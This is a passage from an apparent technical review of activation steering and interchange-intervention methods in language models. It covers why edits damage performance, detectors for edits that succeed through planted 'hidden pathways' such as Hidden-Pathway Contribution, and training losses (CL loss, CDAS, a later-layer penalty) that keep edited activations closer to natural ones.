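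None of these tests measures a manifold. Xu and colleagues posit one and infer validity and the crossing point m₊ from the outputs their model is supposed to explain, without calculating how far the steered activations are from natural ones. Any cause of damage that grows smoothly with steering strength could produce similar curves. The formula also conflicts slightly with their assumption that validity falls as steering gets stronger, because if m₊ is above zero, validity rises until m reaches m₊. Xu and colleagues do observe that slight steering sometimes improves utility, and suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold.

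They also use the analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT. It generally steers better than the alternatives they tested and preserves text quality about as well or better. SPLIT rewards the model for keeping both completions probable and for preferring the positive one. It doesn't penalize leaving a manifold, so its success doesn't confirm the geometric explanation.

### When the damage may have another cause

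Luo and colleagues trace much of the damage from one kind of steering to attention. An attention head scores each position j by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector kⱼ from that position. If we add λr to the query, the score of position j changes by λ(r·kⱼ)/√n, where n is the query's dimension. The attention weights change only if this amount differs between positions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged.

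In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, especially at higher strengths. On mathematics problems, the steered model sometimes claimed that the prompt had not given a price when it had, which is a specific failure to use information in the prompt rather than a general loss of coherence.

The SKOP method finds the components of r that shift attention from these important tokens to the rest. It removes those components in the 20% of heads most at risk and leaves the other heads' steering vectors unchanged.

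| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Truthfulness score | Mathematics (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

SKOP keeps most of the length of the steering vectors but prevents most of the damage, so the distance an edit moves the queries can't explain the damage by itself. Divergence could still be a cause, because the components SKOP removes may be the ones that took the queries outside their natural range. Luo and colleagues did not measure this. They caution that their analysis doesn't extend easily to the residual stream, where an edit changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together.

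The same steering can also do little harm on short texts but much more on long ones. When steered with a vector meant to make it put its answers in quotation marks, the model found facts hidden in a text of 1,000 tokens 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% without steering. At 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 97.8% without steering. Attention is a plausible explanation, since longer texts contain more irrelevant positions that can draw it away from the hidden facts.

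A steered model's scores can fall even if every activation stays natural. A model successfully steered into French will fail a test that accepts only English answers, and so will a model prompted to write in French. Xu and colleagues' utility measure has a similar problem. It falls if steering makes the model more likely to write a third, equally good restaurant review, even though the model has done the task. A useful control is to produce the same behaviour with a prompt and measure how much the score drops. If the prompted model does just as badly, the steered model's lower score is not evidence of divergence.

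When an edit damages a model's performance, the cause may be that the edited activations have diverged from those the model would produce itself. The evidence for this is stronger when the edited activations are measurably far from those of a prompted model showing the same behaviour, and when moving them closer restores performance without weakening the behaviour. Even then, researchers have to check that the correction didn't work in some other way, such as by restoring attention to the right tokens.

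## Detecting edits that succeed by the wrong mechanism

When an edit produces the predicted answer through a dormant circuit, the output doesn't show that anything went wrong. This differs from steering that severely impairs a model's mathematical ability, where the drop in accuracy reveals a problem. To detect the dormant circuit, researchers have to examine the edited activation or what the later layers do with it.

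### Testing the off-manifold part by itself

Grant and colleagues propose a test, which they call Algorithm 1, that splits an edited activation into a natural part and a remainder. For an activation edited to mean class K, it has five steps:

1. Find the n natural class K activations closest to the edited one and compute their mean.
2. Use PCA to find the r directions in which these neighbours vary most. Together with the mean, these directions give a flat approximation to the nearby manifold.
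3. Project the edited activation onto this approximation. The remainder, v, is the off-manifold part of the edit.
4. Add v to each activation in a broader evaluation set and measure how much the output changes.
5. Classify v as harmless if the largest change is within a chosen tolerance, and as harmful otherwise.

This amounts to checking whether v lies in the behavioural null space of the evaluation set.

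We can apply the test to the circuit in which a mean-difference edit turned B1 into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and activated the silent unit u₃. The two natural class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), have mean (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and differ only along (1, −1, 0, 0). The edited activation projects to the mean, which leaves v = (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding v to the class A activations raises their scores from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The test therefore classifies v as harmful for any tolerance below 0.5.

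The result depends on whether the researcher compares scores or classes. A positive score means class A, and both scores were already positive. Adding v doesn't change the class of any of the four natural activations, so a researcher who compares classes would count v as harmless. But the edited B1 is in class A only because of v. The test doesn't detect this because it adds v to natural activations, whose scores are farther from the boundary, rather than to the point that the natural part of the edit reached.

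The flat approximation is also unbounded, so an edit that overshoots along a direction in which the neighbours vary may push the activation far outside its natural range while v stays close to zero. Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm only approximates harmlessness and is least reliable for dormant behavioural changes, which appear only in contexts the evaluation set may leave out.

They also suggest checking which ReLU units an edit switches on. In the example, this check would reveal u₃ immediately. In a language model, though, an unusual edit may change thousands of units, most of which have little influence on the answer.

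### Planting pathways in a trained model

To test a detector, researchers need edits whose mechanism they already know, which an ordinary trained network doesn't provide. Liu and Chen therefore add hidden pathways to trained models. The first version of their preprint, from September 2026, covers only GPT-2 small. The second, from October, adds Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits, including a few repeats on other hardware. Each configuration is a combination of model, task, edit site, pathway type, pathway layer and random seed.

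One task is subject–verb agreement. The other uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he" or "she" depending on the noun. Liu and Chen kept only prompt pairs that the model answered correctly, with an absolute logit difference greater than 1.

Each pathway consists of extra units in an MLP two or four layers after the edited layer. A unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

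where x is the normalised input to that MLP at the final token and u is a fixed direction of length 1. The threshold is

b = (largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt) + δ

The margin δ is a random amount between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of u·x across the prompts.

For example, suppose u·x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 3 on the benchmark. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, and the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. If an edit raises u·x to 5, the unit outputs 1.5. Liu and Chen scale the units so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3, so this edit would raise or lower the logit difference by about 4.5.

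The model's answers to the benchmark prompts stay the same, so its natural mechanism for them is still the one it learned in training. A planted unit might activate on other text, because its threshold is set using only these prompts.

Every configuration has 24 such units. For half of them, u lies among the 64 directions in which the MLP's input varies most, so an edit can activate them by going too far in a natural direction. For the others, u lies among the 200 directions with the least variation, much like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Half of the 24 units are *confirmatory*. A confirmatory unit that reads a high-variance direction pushes towards the answer normally associated with that direction. Low-variance directions carry no information about the class, so the sign of the push is random for units that read them.

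The four families of pathway differ in how the units affect the rest of the network:

| Family | What the planted units do | What is unnatural under an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the residual stream | New units that are otherwise always zero |
| Hijack | Add input to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | Spread the input over 64 such neurons | The values of several neurons |
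| In-range | Spread it over 128 neurons, each clipped to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

The first three families are *unit-visible* because at least one unit leaves its natural range. In an in-range pathway, every neuron has a value it also takes on ordinary prompts.

### The edits and their labels

In a typical configuration, Liu and Chen applied 1,500 edits to prompt pairs that they had not used for training. The edits were of several types:

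- whole-state patching;
- mean-difference addition at up to five times the normal strength;
- one-dimensional DAS, trained before they planted the pathways and applied at 0.2 to 4 times its normal size;
- the same DAS direction, tilted by up to 85° towards a random natural direction;
- DAS trained with the pathways in place;
- *restricted DAS*, also trained with the pathways in place.

Restricted DAS can use only directions perpendicular to the 32 main directions of variation at the site and to the DAS direction from the unmodified model. If the excluded directions carry the whole natural signal, any success must come from something other than that signal.

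After each edit, Liu and Chen run the network again with the planted pathways switched off and compare the logit differences. An edit is *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supply more than half of the margin in favour of the chosen answer. It is a *wrong-mechanism success* if it gives the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off.

Suppose the edit succeeds when the logit difference is positive. If the difference is +4 with the pathways and +1 without them, the pathways supply three-quarters of it, so the edit is pathway-dominated, but it would have succeeded without them. If the values are +2 and −1, the edit is pathway-dominated and also a wrong-mechanism success, because it would have failed without the pathways.

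### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own detector, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), looks at the layers after the edit and needs no labels:

1. Run the unedited network on natural prompts of each class. For every MLP neuron after the site, at the final token, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of its values.
2. Run the edited network and note its answer and its logit difference, LD.
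3. Run the edited network again, but clamp each of these neurons to its natural range for the class that matches the answer. A value inside the range stays the same, and a value outside it moves to the nearest end. The clamping goes layer by layer, so each layer receives input that the earlier clamps have already changed.
4. Measure how much of the margin is gone.

If LD_c is the logit difference after clamping, then

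HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_c)) / (median size of LD on natural prompts)

For example, if the median is 3 and clamping lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, HPC is 1, which means clamping removed as much support for the run's answer as a typical natural run has.

In the small circuit, u₃ is zero on all natural class A activations, so its range is just zero. Clamping u₃ to that range removes the whole score of the edited B1. On the edited B2, all three units have the same values as on A1, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is zero. Algorithm 1 still finds an off-manifold part in the edited B2, and adding that part to A1 raises the score by 0.25. The two tests disagree because Algorithm 1 examines the state the edit creates, while HPC examines only the units that process it.

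HPC may not be exactly zero when an edit lies in the null space of the next weights and so leaves all later activity unchanged, although Liu and Chen say it is zero by construction in that case. By definition, about 0.2% of natural values fall outside the recorded ranges. After an edit at layer 2 of GPT-2 small there are 27,648 later MLP neurons, so clamping would change about 55 of them in an average natural run. The effect is probably small, but it is a reason not to read much into an HPC just above zero.

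This version of HPC clamps every neuron and is called *range clamping*. A stricter version clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs. Another version first projects each layer's activation onto a flat approximation to the 30 nearest natural activations of the same class, then clamps the result. The projection is meant to detect unnatural combinations.

### How well the detectors work

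Liu and Chen score each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector ranks the negative case higher more often than not.

They first tested the detectors on a small synthetic classifier. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful edits, then counted how often it also flagged harmless changes in the null space. The three distances at the edited site flagged 93% to 100% of these changes, Algorithm 1 flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none. The poor result for distances is expected, because a distance increases with any movement away from the natural activations, whether or not later layers respond to it.

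In the language models, site distances are somewhat informative when the comparison includes every edit, successful or not. For unit-visible pathways, nearest-neighbour distance identified pathway-dominated edits with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for range clamping.

But a researcher mostly wants to know which *successful* edits to trust. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting wrong-mechanism edits among the successes, across all four models and all four families. Edits that took the planted route were usually closer to natural activations than the other successes. The same was true on the agreement task in GPT-2 and Qwen, while in the two Pythia models these distances were near chance. Mahalanobis distance and Algorithm 1 sometimes did better, but Algorithm 1's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 depending on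 the model, task and family.

The table shows the results for HPC on the same question. For the three larger models, the values are averages over three random seeds.

| Model and task | Range clamping, unit-visible | Range clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
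| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.89–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.88–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.95–0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The high scores in the first column are partly a result of how Liu and Chen obtain the label. They switch the silent unit off, which is almost the same operation as clamping it to zero. They therefore treat the unit-visible families as a sanity check and an upper bound, and the in-range family as the real test.

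Range clamping is much weaker on that test, except on the agreement task in GPT-2. When every neuron is already within its natural range, clamping does not change the neurons that carry the planted signal. Projection recovers a good part of the difference in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but almost none of it on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen. No detector was reliably above chance on Qwen's gender task, although only 6 of its 24 in-range configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

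Looking only for silent units isn't enough, because hijack and distributed pathways work through neurons that are often active on ordinary prompts. Among successful edits, the stricter version of HPC scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on these pathways.

Liu and Chen also measured how far the later MLP activations were from natural ones, without clamping anything. For unit-visible pathways, this distance scored 0.86 to 0.99 over all edits but only 0.57 to 0.94 among successful edits. So unusual activity in later layers is common even when the answer does not depend on it.

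These averages can hide how much the detectors' performance varies. When Liu and Chen pooled the successful edits from all configurations, range clamping's AUROC for unit-visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. They also reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics card. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and range clamping's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute the change to small numerical differences that lead to different DAS directions.

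### Why the wrong route can look more natural

The reversal for site distances seems surprising because an edit has to create an unnatural state somewhere to activate a planted unit. Liu and Chen suggest that it occurs because small, ordinary-looking edits can change the answer through confirmatory pathways, whereas changing it through the natural mechanism often takes a larger edit.

Suppose an edit of strength m moves the activation a distance m away from natural activations and adds m to a logit difference that starts at −4. The edit succeeds if the final logit difference is positive. A planted pathway activates at m = 3 and adds another 3 to the logit difference for each unit of strength above 3.

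| Strength m | Logit difference, pathway off | Logit difference, pathway on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | Fails |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Succeeds only through the pathway |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | Succeeds either way |

Successes that need the pathway have strengths between 3.25 and 4, and every stronger edit would succeed without it. Distance therefore ranks every wrong-mechanism success below every other success, so its AUROC for detecting them is 0. If we include failures and instead look for edits where the pathway supplies most of the margin, the AUROC is 1, because this happens whenever m is above 3.25.

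The example also shows that the reversal depends partly on the label. At strength 5, the pathway supplies 6 of the 7 units of margin, yet the edit doesn't count as a wrong-mechanism success. HPC measures lost margin, so it too would rank this edit as more suspicious than the one at strength 3.5. This may be one reason range clamping does worse among successful edits than over all edits.

A misleading DAS edit may also be smaller than a natural whole-state patch, because it replaces only part of the activation. Filtering out the largest edits could therefore discard good evidence and keep misleading edits.

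### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

The benchmark also directly answers one question in the dispute between Makelov and Wu, which is whether DAS uses a dormant pathway when it can reach one.

When DAS was trained with the pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated for the three unit-visible families. On the agreement task, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen. The table gives the range over those families for each model, with all figures in percent. The last two columns show the success rate of restricted DAS on the gender task.

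| Model | Gender: DAS success | Gender: successes dominated by pathways | Agreement: successes dominated by pathways | Restricted DAS, with pathways | Restricted DAS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91 | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 12–26 | 1.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78 | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16–20 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85 | 86–97 | 46–47 | 14–18 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39 | 95–100 | 47–76 | 8–10 | 0.1 |

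Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share on the agreement task to a strong natural signal. A shortcut offers little improvement if the ordinary route already works well, so an optimiser should be most likely to use one at sites where the natural signal is weak. Qwen fits this pattern, since edits at the subject token rarely change its answer on the gender task.

Restricted DAS is the clearest case. Without planted pathways, it hardly ever succeeded on the gender task after Liu and Chen excluded the main directions. With unit-visible pathways, its success rate was at least nine times as high, and between 76% and 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of successes were pathway-dominated. Some of the natural signal for agreement apparently lies outside the 32 excluded directions, so restricted DAS can still succeed by using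 it.

DAS relied on in-range pathways much less. They dominated 6% to 25% of its successful edits on the gender task. Clipping each neuron limits how much such a pathway can add to the answer, so an optimiser gains little by using one.

DAS could use the pathways even without training on the modified model. When Liu and Chen applied directions from the unmodified model at up to four times their normal size, unit-visible pathways dominated 39% to 63% of the gender successes in the Pythia models. The optimiser could not have found the pathways during training, so overshooting must be the cause.

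All these percentages depend on the model having a strong pathway. Liu and Chen gave each model 24 units and chose a steep effect for them on the answer. The experiment supports Makelov and colleagues' account of what DAS does when a convenient dormant pathway exists, but it doesn't show how many such pathways training produces.

### Looking for the same sign in unmodified models

To find out whether this happens in practice, Liu and Chen computed HPC for successful edits in models without planted pathways. They counted an edit as suspicious if its HPC was above 1, meaning that range clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. They also tested indirect object identification (IOI) in every model except Pythia-1.4B.

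Very few edits met this criterion. For whole-state patching, mean-difference addition, DAS, and DAS tilted towards a random direction, the share of suspicious successes was at most 0.8% in any model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen then looked at restricted DAS, where a dormant pathway seemed most likely to show up. When they excluded only the main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B. None of its 2,232 successes over three tasks had an HPC above 1, so a second direction that works isn't necessarily an illusion. Liu and Chen think the natural signal extends beyond a few main directions, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues say about distributed representations. However, the 2,232 successes come from only 36 configurations, so they amount to far fewer than 2,232 independent tests.

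Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of the 154 restricted-DAS successes on the agreement task and 10 of the 71 on the gender task were suspicious. All 59 came from edits to the final token at layer 20, and some lost about six natural margins under clamping. At that site, whole-state patching and mean-difference addition produced no suspicious successes, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808.

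None of these edits had an HPC above 1 under the strict version, so they seem to work by pushing normally active neurons outside their natural range rather than by activating silent ones. Their local-PCA distance was also 2.5 to 7 times that of whole-state patches at the same site. This is consistent with the low scores for site distance, which came from comparing successful edits of all types in models with planted pathways.

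Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, because nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to see if the answer changes. Their exploratory test on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which they planted hijack pathways, supports this caution. In that test, 283 successful edits had an HPC above 1, but only 116 successes depended on the planted pathway, so at least 167 of the 283 would have succeeded without it.

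Liu and Chen also measure the limits of their negative results with a positive control. They applied the same criterion to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against frequent reliance on strong, unit-visible pathways, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

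The criterion could also miss weak pathways. Suppose the typical margin is 3, and an edit gives a logit difference of +0.5 that falls to −1 after clamping. The answer depends entirely on the out-of-range activity, but HPC is only 0.5. The planted pathways were usually strong enough to avoid this problem, but natural ones may not be.

### What clamping can miss or distort

HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. It would miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position unless that pathway also drove final-token neurons out of range. This is a serious gap for DAS, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of its excess effect inside the network depends on attention. Liu and Chen also analysed only every second MLP layer in the two largest models, so the reassuring results for Pythia-6.9B are somewhat weaker evidence.

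The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts that the researchers edit, so a value outside those ranges may still be common in other text. Estimating the ranges from separate prompts would be a stricter check.

Clamping is itself an edit, so it can also create unnatural states. Each clamped value lies within a natural range, but the network may never produce all of them together. Later components may also compensate for the change, as they did when McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Liu and Chen warn that this compensation could make HPC overstate how much the Qwen answers depend on out-of-range activity. But HPC seems at least as likely to understate it, because the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured usually keeps the output from falling as far as it otherwise would.

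The size of this error may vary from edit to edit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer.

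The contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 directions pushed against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two other steps with a median error of 9% of the direction's response range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the 52 directions already oppose the main neurons in the unedited model and that an ablation only weakens this opposition, so no backup has to switch on. They chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a model's other components.

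If they are right, the amount of compensation depends on how far an intervention moves a neuron. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average moves it a different distance on each prompt, and so does clamping it to the nearest end of its range. Two edits that depend equally on a hidden pathway could then lose different amounts of margin. The straight-line relationship can't be used to correct the score, because it breaks down beyond the natural values, where the neurons that HPC clamps start out.

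Liu and Chen stress that their planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often training creates similar pathways. They also set several constants without tuning them, including the strength of the pathways and the HPC threshold. No independent group seems to have replicated the benchmark or the Qwen result yet, which is unsurprising for work that first appeared in September 2026.

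## Methods that keep edits closer to natural activations

Dormant circuits are hard to detect after an edit, so several groups have tried to avoid activating them by keeping edited activations closer to natural ones. Resampling and optimal ablation address a related problem for ablations, where the replacement value only has to be uninformative. Edits that should carry specific information need other methods. Some change the training that produces the edit, while others correct the edited activation afterwards or move it along a curved path.

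### Pulling the edit towards natural examples

Ordinary DAS training judges an edit only by the output. The *counterfactual latent (CL) loss*, which Satchel Grant introduced in 2025, also compares the edited activation with natural ones. For each edit, the hypothesised algorithm specifies which values its variables should have afterwards. The researcher collects natural activations from runs where the variables have those values, and averages them to get the CL vector, h_CL. The loss is

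L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises squared distance from the CL vector, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises εL_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the usual cross-entropy and ε sets the weight of L_CL. The network stays fixed, so the new term only changes which subspace DAS learns.

Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network shows how this can help. For an input x, its hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The table shows three directions we could patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

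| Direction patched | Edited activation | Output | Squared distance from (5, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 16 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 24 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₃ | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

All three edits give the source's output, so a loss based on the output can't distinguish between them. The CL loss is lowest for the third, which produces a natural activation and leaves the dormant unit h₂ at zero. This case is easy, though, because the algorithm has only one variable, so the CL vector is the source activation and the best edit is the same as whole-state patching.

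### When no natural example exists

When an edit involves two variables, the combination it aims for may never occur in natural activations. In the earlier example of phrases such as "nine keys", one coordinate, *a*, stores the count, and the sign of another, *b*, determines the verb. Natural plural phrases have *b* = 0.2*a*, while "one key" has (*a*, *b*) = (1, −0.2). The table shows two patches into "nine keys", which starts at (9, 1.8). One patches *b*, and the other patches along the tilted direction (−0.2, 1).

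| Direction | Source | Edited state | Verb | Verb the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | "two keys" | (9, 0.4) | are | are |
| *b* | "one key" | (9, −0.2) | is | is |
| Tilted | "two keys" | (9, 1.8) | are | are |
| Tilted | "one key" | (9.08, 1.42) | are | is |

For the source "two keys", the intended values are nine and plural. Every natural phrase with those values gives (9, 1.8), so the CL loss is lower for the tilted direction, which changes nothing. For the source "one key", the intended values are nine and singular. No phrase has that combination, so there is no CL vector. Only the DAS loss applies, and it is lower for *b*. If ε is too large, training could settle on the tilted direction, which keeps the activation more natural but doesn't control the verb.

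The CL vector may also be a poor target because it is an average. In Grant and colleagues' four-number circuit, class A has two natural activations, and the circuit assigns every point between them to class A except their average. An edit that minimised the CL loss perfectly would therefore fail in this circuit.

The labels also come from the hypothesis being tested. If the network doesn't represent the algorithm's variables, activations with the same labels may have little in common, and their average may not resemble any of them.

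### What the CL loss achieved

Grant and colleagues added the CL loss to the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a public tutorial that reproduces a main result of *Interpretability at Scale*. They varied only the loss weight, ε. At small weights, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between natural and edited activations fell, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly.

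The lower distance is unsurprising, since the loss penalises distance directly. The sustained accuracy is more informative, because it means ordinary Boundless DAS created more divergence than it needed to reach that accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values, so it is hard to say how much divergence remained.

The loss also requires natural examples with exactly the intended values, and the dataset contained few of these because the task uses continuous quantities. Grant and colleagues therefore had to generate a suitable token sequence for every edit. They could do this because they knew how to construct prompts for the task. This may not be possible when a variable is harder to control through text.

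They also restricted the loss to the subspaces assigned to the algorithm's variables, leaving out the other dimensions, where divergence is more likely to be harmless. For each variable, the loss compares the part of the edited activation in the variable's subspace with the corresponding part of the CL vector. Each update treats the CL part as a fixed target, so the optimiser can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the edit.

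The modified loss can train an alignment without the DAS loss. To test this, Grant and colleagues simulated activations of 18 numbers each. Two define ten classes, arranged in a two-by-five grid, and the other 16 are noise. They trained a small classifier on these activations and then aligned it using each loss alone. The alignment was an invertible linear map, which is more flexible than a rotation.

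| Training loss | EMD along the two class features | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss alone | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified CL loss alone | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

These results include classes held out from training. Both accuracies are close to perfect, so the results differ mainly in distance. The comparison slightly favours the CL loss, because Grant and colleagues kept the alignment with the highest IIA from each DAS run but the one with the lowest EMD from each CL run.

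They used a harder test to see whether lower divergence has a practical benefit. They divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained a classifier and an alignment on each group, and tested each alignment on the other group. The CL loss gave higher accuracy than the DAS loss.

Across 30 training runs, a higher EMD during training predicted lower accuracy on the other group, with an R² of 0.73. The fitted slope was −0.34. If that slope applied to the improvement in the table, the 0.025 reduction in EMD would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the correlation.

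None of these experiments contained a known hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating one but doesn't rule one out. They also note that the modified loss has been tried only in simple settings and reduces both harmful and harmless divergence.

### Matching the model's own output distribution

Where the CL loss uses natural activations as targets, Concept DAS (CDAS) uses natural outputs. Bao (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering*, presents it as a steering method built on DAS. CDAS learns a direction w of length 1 and sets the activation's value along it to a chosen number a:

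ĥ = h + (a − w·h)w

During CDAS training, the steering strength a comes from values that the model's own activations take along the direction w, whereas in ordinary steering the researcher tunes the strength by hand. Bao argues that this makes edited activations less likely to go off-distribution. The same formula can introduce a concept or suppress it, depending on a.

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* attributes overfitting and unnatural text in other steering methods to their strong training objectives. It hypothesizes that good steering requires finding the model's internal mechanism rather than enforcing an outside preference. CDAS therefore trains the edited run to match the output distribution the model itself produces in the counterfactual context. A blog post about the method, *Concept Distributed Alignment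 Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, compares this to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under an instruction.

CDAS measures the mismatch by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 on the source prompt and "are" the remaining 0.3. One edit also gives "is" 0.7, and another gives it 0.99. DAS training minimizes cross-entropy, which is 0.36 for the first edit and 0.01 for the second, so it favors the edit that overshoots. CDAS training favors the matching edit because it minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for the first edit and about 0.10 for the second.

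This removes the reward for making the model more confident than it would naturally be, much as the target-aimed objectives of Tanyel and Ayvaz do. But an unnatural state can also produce the right distribution. In the three-unit network, let w be the misleading direction, the normalised sum of h₁ and h₂. If we set a to the source's natural value along w, the edited network returns exactly the source's output for every pair of inputs. The edit meets both of CDAS's conditions but still works through the dormant unit.

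A value that is common along w may also be rare in combination with the rest of the activation, as can happen with any partial patch. Liu and Chen's benchmark did not include CDAS. Running CDAS on it would be one way to measure how often the method finds dormant pathways in practice.

### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

Liu and Chen apply their penalty to the MLP layers after the edited site, because that is where a dormant pathway has its effect. For each of these layers, they use PCA to find the directions that contain 99% of the natural variation for the intended class, up to 256 directions. They measure how much of the final token's MLP activation lies outside the subspace these directions span, relative to the activation's size. They average this over the layers, multiply it by 5 and add it to the DAS loss.

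The penalty requires natural examples of each answer class, but not of every combination of variables. It assumes that natural activity for a class fits in a flat subspace. It could therefore penalize a valid state that the examples don't cover, or fail to penalize an unnatural state that lies too far along a natural direction.

Liu and Chen tested it on GPT-2 small using their benchmark of planted pathways. They edited layer 2 and planted the pathways in layer 4. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of edits that succeeded on the gender task, and the second is the percentage of those successes in which planted pathways supplied most of the margin.

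| Pathway | DAS | DAS with penalty | Restricted DAS | Restricted DAS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98.0 / 98.5 | 87.0 / 4.5 | 52.5 / 100 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Hijack | 94.0 / 100 | 88.0 / 4.7 | 66.0 / 100 | 17.0 / 100 |
| Distributed | 96.0 / 100 | 89.0 / 4.5 | 34.5 / 100 | 30.0 / 92.3 |
| In-range | 90.0 / 0 | 88.5 / 0 | 3.0 / 40 | 6.5 / 0 |

For the three families that push individual neurons outside their natural range, adding the penalty changed the mechanism behind nearly all DAS successes but lowered the success rate by only 6 to 11 percentage points. The natural mechanism was evidently available and almost as effective, but training with cross-entropy alone had tended to lead DAS to the planted one.

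Restricted DAS can't use the main natural directions at the site. The penalty made its successes less common, but planted pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. A penalty discourages solutions without ruling them out, so if the wrong route is the only one that lowers the cross-entropy enough, optimisation may still lead to it. Liu and Chen conclude that researchers should not trust results from restricted subspaces even with the penalty.

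This is a practical problem because a researcher studying an unmodified model doesn't know in advance whether a site carries the natural signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz's check gives some indication, since a penalised edit at a site with no whole-state effect is suspect even if it succeeds.

These runs didn't test whether the penalty can prevent DAS from using in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS didn't rely on them even without the penalty. On the agreement task, ordinary DAS rarely used any planted pathway, so the penalty had little to correct there either. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded on at most 1% of agreement examples.

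The evidence is still narrow. Each run had 900 edits across all types, with two random seeds for the gender task and one for agreement, and Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on a larger model. But they tested directly whether edits worked through the wrong mechanism, which an improvement in distance or fluency can't show.

### Projecting the edit onto nearby natural activations

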